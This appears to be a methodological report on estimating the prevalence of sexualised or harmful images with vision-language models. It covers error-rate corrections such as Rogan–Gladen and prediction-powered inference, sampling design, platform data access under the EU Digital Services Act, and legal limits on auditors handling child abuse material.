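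A model can look stable across prompts and still give very different counts of unsafe posts. Gemma 4, one of the open-weight models, kept the same decision on 95% of the random posts however much of the policy it received. Its decision changed on the other 5%, which is about twice the share of posts that were unsafe.

### Error rates depend on the mix of images

Gemini's false positive rate was about 50 times higher in the moderated set than in the random set, even though the model and policy were the same. Safe posts got into the moderated set only because Bluesky's service had already flagged them, so most were borderline, while the safe posts in the random set were mostly ordinary conversation. An auditor who applied the moderated set's error rates to the random posts would expect Gemini to mark 69% of them, but it marked 2.9%.

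Recall also fell, from 0.97 to 0.67. By definition, Bluesky's service had caught all the unsafe posts in the moderated set, but it had caught only 3 of the 24 in the random set. The other 21 were presumably less blatant and harder for any system to recognise.

Medical researchers call this pattern the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most conditions lie on a continuum, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. Error rates therefore depend on how many such people a study includes. A test developed among high-risk patients will typically have a lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate in the general population. Gemini's sensitivity and false positive rate were likewise lower on the random posts than on the moderated ones.

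A study can also make a test look too good by leaving out people near the cut-off. In a hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial throat infections has a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 3% when researchers compare hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 8%. At a prevalence of 10%, a doctor who relied on the first study would think a positive result was right 78% of the time, but the true figure would be 50%. A test set of only pornographic images and landscapes would mislead an auditor in the same way, because platforms also contain many beach photographs and underwear advertisements.

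The best evidence from a real platform is about text. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had people label 240,000 random tweets from a single day, of which 0.7% on average were hateful. The average precision of hate speech detectors, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs, was 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Much of that drop is due to rarity alone, because a detector that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets. *NaijaHate* (2024) puts that share at 31% in English academic datasets. The detectors also confused hateful tweets with tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful tweets and made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors rated most hateful. The detectors were older and smaller than current models, but a VLM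 that counts sexualised images has to make a similar distinction between those and non-sexualised images of swimwear.

The mix of harmless images can also change while the share of harmful ones stays the same. Suppose a model wrongly marks 10% of harmless beach and fitness pictures and 0.1% of other harmless images as harmful, and finds 67% of the harmful ones. Beach and fitness pictures make up 10% of a platform's harmless images in January and 30% in July. If 0.5% of all images are harmful in both months, an auditor who counts the model's labels will report that 1.4% are harmful in January and 3.4% in July. The same false difference could appear between two platforms whose users post different kinds of harmless images.

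Dobi and colleagues partly defend inflated figures. When specialists at Pinterest review the model's false positives, they find that most are borderline and few are harmless, so the measured trend still partly reflects how unpleasant the service is to use. They still count these items as errors because the metric has to match the written policy. The defence is even weaker for an auditor who accuses a company of spreading harmful images, since the company can publish the borderline ones and ask what was wrong with them.

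Pinterest draws the items for its human checks from the same random sample that produces the estimate, so the error rates apply to the current mix of posts. It also weights those rates by views, because a model may do worse on the most-viewed posts. An auditor whose images are a random sample of a defined population can do the same, and then use the measured error rates to correct the estimate. If the auditor found the images by searching for suspicious words or accounts, the harmless ones will resemble Bluesky's moderated posts more than its random ones, and a false positive rate from a general test set will be far too low.

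## Correcting a prevalence estimate with human labels

To correct a prevalence estimate, an auditor needs a calibration sample, meaning images that both people and the model have labelled. The auditor uses the model's errors on this sample to adjust the count from a much larger set that only the model has labelled.

Suppose an auditor draws 20,500 images at random from everything a chatbot posted in one month. A VLM labels all of them, and human coders label 500, again chosen at random. Among the 20,000 images that no person has coded, the model marks 2,700 as sexualised, or 13.5%. The other 500 give this table:

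| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human says yes | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Human says no | 24 | 422 | 446 |
| Total | 72 | 428 | 500 |

The true prevalence in this invented month is 10%, which the auditor does not know. The simplest estimate ignores the model and uses only the coders' labels. They marked 54 of 500 images, or 10.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 13.5%. The interval based on the model's labels alone is far narrower, 13.0% to 14.0%, but excludes the true prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this problem with 1,000 labels from an imperfect model. Intervals based on the raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

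### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these corrections in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the apparent prevalence equation for the true prevalence:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The apparent prevalence comes from the large set, and the two error rates come from the calibration sample. Here the sensitivity is 48/54, or 0.889, and the false positive rate is 24/446, or 0.054:

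(0.135 − 0.054) / (0.889 − 0.054) ≈ 0.097

The interval has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. With θ for the estimated prevalence, p for the apparent prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

[p(1 − p)/20,000 + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/446 + θ² s(1 − s)/54] / (s − f)²

This gives an interval of 7.2%–12.3%. Lee and colleagues use a small-sample adjustment that would widen it to 7.1%–12.4%.

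Adding the 20,000 model labels made the interval only slightly narrower than the one from the 500 human labels alone. Labelling another million images with the model wouldn't help either, because about 80% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about the false positive rate, and only 5% comes from the large set. The formula also uses the human labels only to estimate error rates, and leaves out the fact that 54 of 500 random images were positive.

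The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the error rates in the calibration sample also hold in the large set. In this audit, the rates differ only by chance because the auditor drew both sets at random from the same month.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate. It measures how far the model's count is from the human count on the same images, then subtracts the difference:

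prevalence = model's share in the large set − (model's share − human share in the calibration sample)

In the calibration sample, the model marked 14.4% of images and the coders 10.8%, so the model's share was 3.6 points too high. Subtracting 3.6 points from 13.5% gives a corrected estimate of 9.9%, with an interval of 7.7% to 12.1%.

The correction assumes that the calibration sample is drawn at random from the collection. The model's errors can follow any pattern. For example, the model could label drawings badly and photographs well, and the average correction would still be right as long as both were equally likely to be sent to a coder.

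The plain version can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. When a category is rare, the plain version's variance depends mostly on the share of images that the model mislabels, while the variance of a human-only estimate depends on the share that is positive. In this audit, the model mislabelled 30 of 500 images and 54 were positive, so the method helps. If the model had mislabelled 80, the auditor would have got a more precise estimate by discarding its labels.

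A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by using only part of the correction:

prevalence = human share + λ × (model's share in the large set − model's share in the calibration sample)

Setting λ to 0 gives the human-only estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. The auditor calculates the best value from the calibration sample, and it falls towards 0 as the model's labels become less informative. Here it is about 0.64:

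10.8 + 0.64 × (13.5 − 14.4) ≈ 10.2

The calibration sample happened to contain a larger share of images that the model marks as positive than the large set does. It therefore probably also contained too large a share of truly sexualised images, so the estimate based on human labels should be lowered slightly.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 13.5% | 13.0% to 14.0% |
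| 500 human labels alone | 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.7% | 7.2% to 12.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.9% | 7.7% to 12.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 10.2% | 8.4% to 12.1% |

The tuned estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,070 human labels alone, so the auditor needs about 570 fewer labels with the model.

Theory predicts the order of the last three rows. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible without further information or assumptions. The paper's formulas imply a rule that an auditor can apply after a small pilot. Let r be the correlation between the model's labels and the coders' labels on a random sample. With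 practically unlimited model labels, the tuned method has 1 − r² times the variance of the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen has (1 − r²)/r² times that variance, so it improves on the human labels alone only when r² is above one half. In this audit r² is 0.545, so the factors are 0.455 for the tuned method and 0.835 for Rogan–Gladen.

### Design-based supervised learning

Sometimes an auditor wants to send suspicious images to human coders more often than ordinary ones. Design-based supervised learning allows this if the auditor sets and records each image's chance of human coding. The method replaces every label with a corrected one:

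corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of human coding

For images that no person coded, the corrected label is the prediction, which in the simplest case is the VLM's label, 1 or 0. Suppose people code one in five of the images that the model marks and one in fifty of the rest. If a coder finds a sexualised image that the model missed, its corrected label is 0 + 1/0.02 = 50. A false alarm gets 1 − 1/0.2 = −4. The average of the corrected labels over the collection is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, even though these values make no sense for a single image, because the missed image represents fifty unmarked images of which people saw only one. If every image has the same chance of human coding, the average is essentially the plain prediction-powered estimate.

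Social scientists mainly use the corrected labels as a variable in a further analysis. In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025) use the method to study which visual features make protest images look violent, what images people shared on Twitter in the Black Lives Matter movement, and how US news outlets reported on migrant caravans. They find that even the small errors of a very accurate system can substantially bias such analyses and invalidate their confidence intervals. An auditor would need the method to claim, for example, that sexualised images attract more views than others, because the model's errors may be related to views.

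The guarantee requires every image to have a known, nonzero chance of being coded by a person. If coders skip the most disturbing images, the recorded chances are wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), the key strength of design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference is that they make no assumptions about the AI's errors. The paper proposes replacing human labels with a combination of several imperfect measurements. That may suit a researcher with no budget for coders, but an audited company could fairly object that nobody had looked at the images.

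### Unstable and impossible results

The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, or Youden's J, so a small J magnifies errors in the inputs. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.50 has a J of 0.10, and marks 51% of images as positive when the true prevalence is 10%. The corrected estimate is 25% if the auditor's calibration sample puts the false positive rate at 0.48, and −12.5% if it puts the rate at 0.52. A calibration sample would have to be very large to rule out an error of 0.02 in the false positive rate.

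An estimate is negative whenever the apparent prevalence is lower than the false positive rate, and above 100% whenever it is higher than the sensitivity. Neither happens by much if the error rates come from a large random sample of the same collection. They are a likely result when the rates come from elsewhere. On the moderated posts of ModerationBench, which Bluesky's service had already flagged, the results of Majumdar and colleagues give Gemini a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.68. Suppose an auditor uses these rates to correct the 3.3% apparent prevalence for random posts:

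(0.033 − 0.68) / (0.97 − 0.68) ≈ −2.23

The estimated prevalence is minus 223%. The rates from the near-moderated posts, 0.87 and about 12%, also give a negative figure.

A negative prevalence estimate is a sign that something is wrong, so auditors should not round it up to zero without saying so. Errors that produce a plausible estimate are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. For example, the earlier model has a sensitivity of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. On a platform where 0.5% of images are harmful, it would mark 1.8% of all images as harmful. If a general test set had put the false positive rate at 1.0%, the corrected prevalence would be about 1.3%, two and a half times the true value.

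Rogan–Gladen also fails when the model marks nothing as positive. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With an apparent prevalence of zero, Rogan–Gladen can only return zero or less, whatever the true rate. Prediction-powered inference handles this case better because, with no model positives, its estimate is the share of positives in the human-labelled sample. The check flagged nothing mainly because the developers had not connected the language model's quality scores to the pass-or-fail verdict, although the model often detected problems. An auditor whose pipeline returns no positives should therefore look for a software fault before reporting a prevalence of zero.

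Zhang and colleagues also illustrate how much a corrected estimate can vary when error rates are poorly known. If a check with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flags 10% of cases, the corrected prevalence is 29% assuming a sensitivity of 0.22 and a false positive rate of 5%, but 56% assuming a sensitivity of 0.18 and no false positives.

### Whether error rates carry over

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may hope to measure a model's error rates once and reuse them next month, or on another platform. Only Rogan–Gladen allows this. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the calibration sample and the target collection have different prevalences, provided that the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. Suppose the auditor of the invented month had calibrated on 250 sexualised and 250 other images, picked at random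 within each group, and the model had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%. The plain prediction-powered estimate would be 16%, because misses outnumber false alarms in a half-positive sample, so the correction raises the estimate when it should lower it. Design-based weights would fix this error, but only if the auditor knew each image's chance of selection.

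Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators typically use the same model and prompt on both sets. ModerationBench shows that using the same model and prompt is not enough, since Gemini's false positive rate differed about fifty-fold between the moderated and the random posts.

The assumption is easier to defend within one kind of image. In the earlier example, the model's false positive rates for beach and fitness pictures and for other harmless images stayed constant, but its overall false positive rate rose from 1.1% in January to 3.1% in July as the mix changed. An auditor who had measured the two rates separately and could count the beach pictures in July could have calculated the new overall rate. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar extension, in which error rates depend on other known features of the item. This works only for features that the auditor has thought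 of and can measure.

Two papers from 2026, both using text, test what happens when error rates do not carry over. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the language model Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. With one shared set of error rates, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected grades also wrongly put Gemma behind, but by only 13 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true gap but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference, using human-verified answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at 15 points.

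In an audit comparing platforms instead of models, the same error would rank two companies in the wrong order and show a wide margin between them. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the groups before using the same error rates for both, but passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction gave a gap of 9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

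*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer for unsupported claims in chatbot answers about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 was 0.92 over all six ways of prompting the chatbot, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% between them. By the scorer's labels, one kind of pressure raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points over a neutral prompt. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with separate error rates for each way of prompting, reduced that to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to use. The calibration sample had only 48 answers for each way of prompting. The evidence is limited because the reference labels came from another language model and a statistical test could not rule out that the differences in false positive rates were due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting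 a 10-point difference in false positive rates would take about 292 negative answers for each way of prompting.

Given these results, reusing error rates from an earlier collection is rarely justified. The only convincing way to check them on a new collection is to have people label a random sample of it, and an auditor who has that sample can use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't assume that the old error rates still hold. Old error rates are useful for planning how many labels to buy, and perhaps for an estimate that the auditor describes as provisional.

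### How Pinterest measures prevalence

For more than a year, Pinterest has produced daily estimates of the share of views that go to violating content. Dobi and colleagues describe the method in enough detail to show what an outside auditor could copy.

The population is every item that at least one user saw that day. Each item has a view count and a risk score, which comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The system samples items at random, with probability roughly proportional to views times risk score. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, and a small constant keeps every item's probability above zero.

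A sample chosen this way contains far too many violations, so the system weights each item by its views divided by its chance of selection. The views cancel out, which leaves a weight of about 1 divided by the risk score. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 100 items with a score of 0.5, of which 60 violate the policy, and 900 items with a score of 0.05, of which 9 do. The high-risk items count 2 each and the others 20 each:

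(60 × 2 + 9 × 20) / (100 × 2 + 900 × 20) = 300 / 18,200 ≈ 1.6%

The raw share in the sample is 6.9%. A poor risk score does not bias the estimate. In simulations, making the score much worse left the bias below 0.3% of the true value but widened the interval by 63%.

A multimodal language model then labels the sample, which in the published examples is 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. It receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a reason and a confidence level.

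Before a metric goes live, its results must match, within set limits, a majority vote of three human labels per item. Afterwards, reviewers label a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically retests the model on fresh expert labels. These tests matter because the choice of model can change the count. In one policy area, the recall of individual leading models ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models came closer to the reviewer, with an F1 score 1.8 points lower in that area and 0.6 points lower in another.

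Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected estimate on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric has to detect. Leaving the correction off below those limits is sensible because a very low false positive rate is hard to estimate, and the noise added by correcting for it every day could outweigh the bias removed. An auditor using an ordinary VLM will rarely have a false positive rate that low. Gemini's rate on random Bluesky posts, for example, was nearly half of its apparent prevalence.

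Only a platform has a complete list of what users saw, including view counts and the content it later removed, and existing risk scores for every item. An auditor with a large random set of images can produce a substitute for the scores by running a cheap model over all of them. Anyone can do the weighting, labelling, human checks and correction, but without view counts the result is a share of images rather than of views. Pinterest also keeps its absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can verify the method on the simulated data that Dobi and colleagues describe, but not Pinterest's results.

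### How many human labels a rare category needs

For a random sample coded by hand, the required size follows from the standard error. If θ is the prevalence and d is the margin of error as a fraction of θ, the number of labels is about

3.84 × (1 − θ) / (d² × θ)

| True prevalence | Labels for a margin of ±50% | Labels for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |
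| 0.5% | 3,100 | 19,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 |

In the first column, a margin of ±50% at a prevalence of 1% means an interval of 0.5% to 1.5%. The margin depends mainly on the number of positives in the sample, which is about 15 for the first column and a little under 100 for the second. With so few positives, the first column is only a rough guide, and the auditor should calculate an exact interval. If a sample contains no positives, the upper limit on prevalence is about 3 divided by the number of images. For example, an auditor who finds no harmful images in a sample of 500 can say that the prevalence is probably below 0.6%.

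Stratified sampling reduces these numbers. The auditor divides the collection into groups before any human coding, samples each group at its own rate, and adds up the results. Take the earlier collection of 100,000 images with 500 harmful ones, where the model marks about 1,828 images, 335 of them correctly. The auditor can afford 2,000 human labels. A simple random sample would contain about 10 harmful images and give an interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.8%. Instead, the auditor sends coders 300 of the marked images and 1,700 of the others. Suppose they find 55 harmful images in the first group and 3 in the second:

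1,828 × 55/300 + 98,172 × 3/1,700 ≈ 335 + 173 = 508

Stratification gives an estimate of 0.51% with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.3 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 4,400 labels to match that precision. In this example, the model labels are much more useful for choosing which images people code than for adjusting the estimate afterward. Applying tuned prediction-powered inference to a simple random sample would reduce the variance by at most 12%, compared with 55% for stratification.

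Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three harmful images in the unmarked group, each of which represents about 58 images. Coding all 1,828 marked images and no others would leave out harmful images in the unmarked group, but it would establish a minimum of 335 harmful images. That minimum would need no correction, and the company could challenge it only by disputing individual images.

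Dividing the images more finely helps further. The auditor could make a middle group of images that one model marks and another does not, or divide the images by a risk score, as Pinterest in effect does. In production, using risk scores raised the share of violations in Pinterest's sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But sampling can favour risky images too heavily. In Pinterest's simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power before sampling made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-risk items then carried enormous weights.

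These calculations all assume that the coders make no mistakes, and such mistakes matter more as the category becomes rarer. If coders wrongly mark 1% of harmless images, they will report about 1.5% where the truth is 0.5%, and every method in this section will reproduce that error. For a rare category, having two people check each positive is better than spending the same money on more images.

### When to code by hand

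An auditor who needs only one overall figure for a common category can often code images by hand without using a model. If about half of a chatbot's images are sexualised, hand-coding a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. That is precise enough for most public claims, and the company can't dispute the figure by criticising the model.

With a rarer category, the decision depends on how closely the model's labels follow the coders'. The next table shows the formulas' results for the random posts in ModerationBench, given the counts from the previous section and unlimited model labels. A figure above 1 means the auditor would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

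| Variance relative to human labels alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.65 | 0.83 |

These figures are rough because they rest on only 24 unsafe posts, but the pattern is clear. An auditor who used GPT-5.6 with Rogan–Gladen would need five times as many human labels as one who coded a random sample by hand and counted the positives. Even the tuned method would save only about a sixth of the labels needed for hand coding.

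Lee and colleagues derive a formula for how accurate a model must be for Rogan–Gladen to improve on human labels alone. If the model is equally accurate on positives and negatives, it must be at least 85% accurate when half the items are positive, 93% when 10% are, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven language models they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough, but one small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

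A pilot of a few hundred random images can show whether correction is worthwhile, if it contains enough positives. If r² is below about 0.1, the tuned correction saves less than a tenth of the labels, which is too little to justify the extra work and room for dispute. The auditor should then publish the hand-coded estimate and use the model, if at all, to divide the images into groups before the coders begin. Correction is more worthwhile when r² is high and the auditor also wants figures for many countries, weeks or kinds of image, since hand-coding each of them separately would cost too much. Each figure needs human labels from the country, week or kind of image it covers, or a stated assumption that the model errs there as it does elsewhere.

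## Images an auditor cannot collect, view or send to a model

The corrections in the previous section need a random sample in which people can view, and a model labels, every image. With harmful imagery, a platform may withhold images, the law may forbid people to view them, or a model's provider may block them. The missing images are often the ones the audit is about, so a larger sample of the others doesn't help.

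### Getting the images

In the EU, an auditor can ask for data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that regulates online platforms. The article applies only to services the European Commission has designated as very large, roughly those with 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them, and Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

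Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) covers public data, and ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator, confirms that researchers at non-profit organisations can use it. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, and only "vetted" researchers can apply. According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks and publish their results free of charge. These conditions exclude most newsrooms and campaigns from this second route.

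The second route could in principle give an auditor the full list of what users saw that Pinterest has, but so far it has produced nothing. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had obtained access by then. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference in September that regulators still had not approved any applications.

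The regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on applications, and for most platforms that country is Ireland. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on the first day and included two people who had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. After about 80 working days, the team learned that it had failed on five of seven points, including proof of its members' status as researchers and of their independence from commercial interests. That delay is too long for an auditor who wants to measure a sudden flood of images.

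The public route is quicker, but the platform itself decides whether to grant access. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, asked X for data to help it detect tools that undress people in photographs. X replied that the application did not show a link to systemic risks in the EU, and it had sent the same text to many other applicants. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and got no answer. Marsh adds in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple and Google gave access to data from their app stores fairly readily, while Meta attached burdensome rules.

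In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on data access. X is challenging the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to screen applications faster, charge nothing, and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape (automatically collect) public data. X has until January 2027, six months, to carry out the plan, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of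 data" without defining them, and that it can still obstruct scrapers by technical means.

An auditor who scrapes without permission may be sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, over its research on hate speech, arguing that the group had broken the platform's terms by scraping and had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a district court dismissed the case in March 2024 and X appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes the judges as sceptical. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. CCDH may well win, but a smaller group could reasonably decide against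 any audit that might lead to three years of litigation.

Some auditors buy data instead. For its analysis of Grok, the New York Times used posts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). This avoids scraping, but the auditor has to rely on the seller's claim that the collection is complete. If it isn't, nobody knows each image's chance of selection, and the auditor's calculated sampling error covers only part of the uncertainty.

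Outsiders cannot buy or scrape images that users never post. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that after X restricted Grok's public account, Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. An auditor can establish this with test requests, but those requests don't show how often users ask for such pictures, so nobody outside the company knows what share of generated images is sexualised.

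### Posts that platforms leave out or delete

Researchers with approved access to a platform's data can still receive a filtered set of posts. Bekavac and Palmieri describe an audit in which researchers used controlled accounts to record everything that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed showed them during two elections. The researchers then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research interfaces. Instagram's interface omits accounts below a certain number of followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the recorded posts.

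*TikTok's Research API* (2025) found a similar gap using data donated by users. The researchers checked 70,239 posts on TikTok itself. About 36% were no longer public or never had been, but 62.7% were public and the research interface did not return them.

Such gaps change which population the estimate describes. An auditor who labels a random sample from Instagram's interface learns only about accounts with many followers. If small anonymous accounts post most of the harmful images, the estimate is too low, and human labelling won't reveal the error because coders never see the excluded images.

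The interfaces also omit information about the posts they do return. For one Instagram post, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that the platform sent 236 data fields to a browser but offered researchers only 100. Bekavac and Palmieri say the missing fields include moderation labels and labels for AI-generated content, which an auditor could use to divide a sample into groups before coding, much as Pinterest uses its risk scores. TikTok's view counts can be up to ten days old, so a share of views calculated for recent posts may be very inaccurate.

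Auditors also lose images when posts are deleted. In the same audit, between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules. Some of those posts had already reached millions of views.

Suppose users post 10,000 images, of which 2,000 (20%) are sexualised. Before the auditor collects them, the platform deletes half of the sexualised images and 5% of the others. The auditor then finds 1,000 sexualised images among the remaining 8,600, or 11.6%. That figure is correct for the images still online, and the company deserves credit for the deletions, but 11.6% is a poor measure of what people were exposed to beforehand.

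Deletion can also push an estimate up. Say the auditor had a model label all 10,000 images on the day they appeared, kept only the links, and asked people to check a sample a month later. The deleted half of the sexualised images were the blatant ones, of which the model had found 95%. Of the milder ones that remain it had found 70%. Its sensitivity on the day was therefore 82.5%, but the coders can measure only 70%. With a false positive rate of 5%, the model marked 20.5% of the images, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

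(0.205 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.238

instead of 20%. The safest course is to draw the human sample on the day of collection and keep copies wherever the law allows. If the auditor has only links, the number of dead ones in the sample belongs in the published results.

### Images that people may not look at

Keeping copies of child sexual abuse material is usually a crime. US federal law forbids knowingly possessing, producing or distributing it. The statute offers a narrow defence to somebody who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities, without letting anyone else see them. An auditor who showed the images to a second coder could not use this defence.

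In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 cover indecent photographs of children. The 1978 Act also covers images that look like photographs, including realistic AI output. A 2009 law covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. Courts have treated a deliberate download as making a copy, so an auditor who scrapes a collection that probably contains such images takes a legal risk before anyone opens a file. Having a legitimate reason for possession is a defence, but the auditor would have to prove it in court.

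These rules prevent most of the steps that make reference labels credible. The auditor cannot train coders on real examples, have two of them label the same images or calculate their agreement. The auditor also cannot give the images to a critic who wants to repeat the work.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception for testing in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce abuse material. These tests would be valuable to a developer about to release a model, but they would not measure how prevalent such material is, as an audit of prevalence does.

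### Hotlines and known images

In Britain, an auditor who is not allowed to view suspected abuse material can report it to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline whose analysts are allowed to assess it and get criminal material removed. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes 17 analysts, who search for material and handle reports, and 14 assessors, who record details such as the apparent age of each child. Five more people check the accuracy and consistency of the assessments and answer to a different director. This check is more independent than those of most academic coding teams, although the document gives no agreement coefficient.

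Hotline decisions still make awkward reference labels because they follow British criminal law rather than the auditor's codebook. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the national police database. A significant share did not qualify as criminal, in some cases because nobody could be completely sure that they showed a child. If an auditor treats those uncertain cases as true negatives, a model's correct flag on an image of a 16-year-old can be counted as a false positive.

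In October 2025 the IWF added a category, "exploitative", for images that sexualise a minor without reaching the criminal threshold, or where age is in doubt. In just over two months it placed more than 72,000 images in this category, including some it had earlier assessed as lawful. An auditor who compares decisions from before and after the change has to allow for it.

Analysts cannot inspect every image on a platform, but software can search for images they have already assessed without anyone having to view them again. It converts each file into a hash, a short string that identifies the file, and compares the hash with a list of hashes from confirmed material. With the hashes IWF describes, changing a single pixel produces a different string. Other systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can still match an image after small changes like resizing.

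In the best-known audit of this kind, from 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel first narrowed the list using LAION's own scores for unsafe content, then had the linked images compared with PhotoDNA hashes and looked for close neighbours of the matches. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations with the authority to check confirmed 1,008 of them. The findings discredited the dataset, and its maintainers took it offline. The count was a minimum estimate of prevalence, because the search could miss an image if its link was dead, its score for unsafe content was low, or it was not on the hash list.

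The bigger gap today is newly made material. A hash list can recognise an image or video only after a person has reviewed it, and AI generators produce new material every time. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that IWF analysts found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos that year, compared with 13 the year before. Part of the increase may reflect where the analysts searched.

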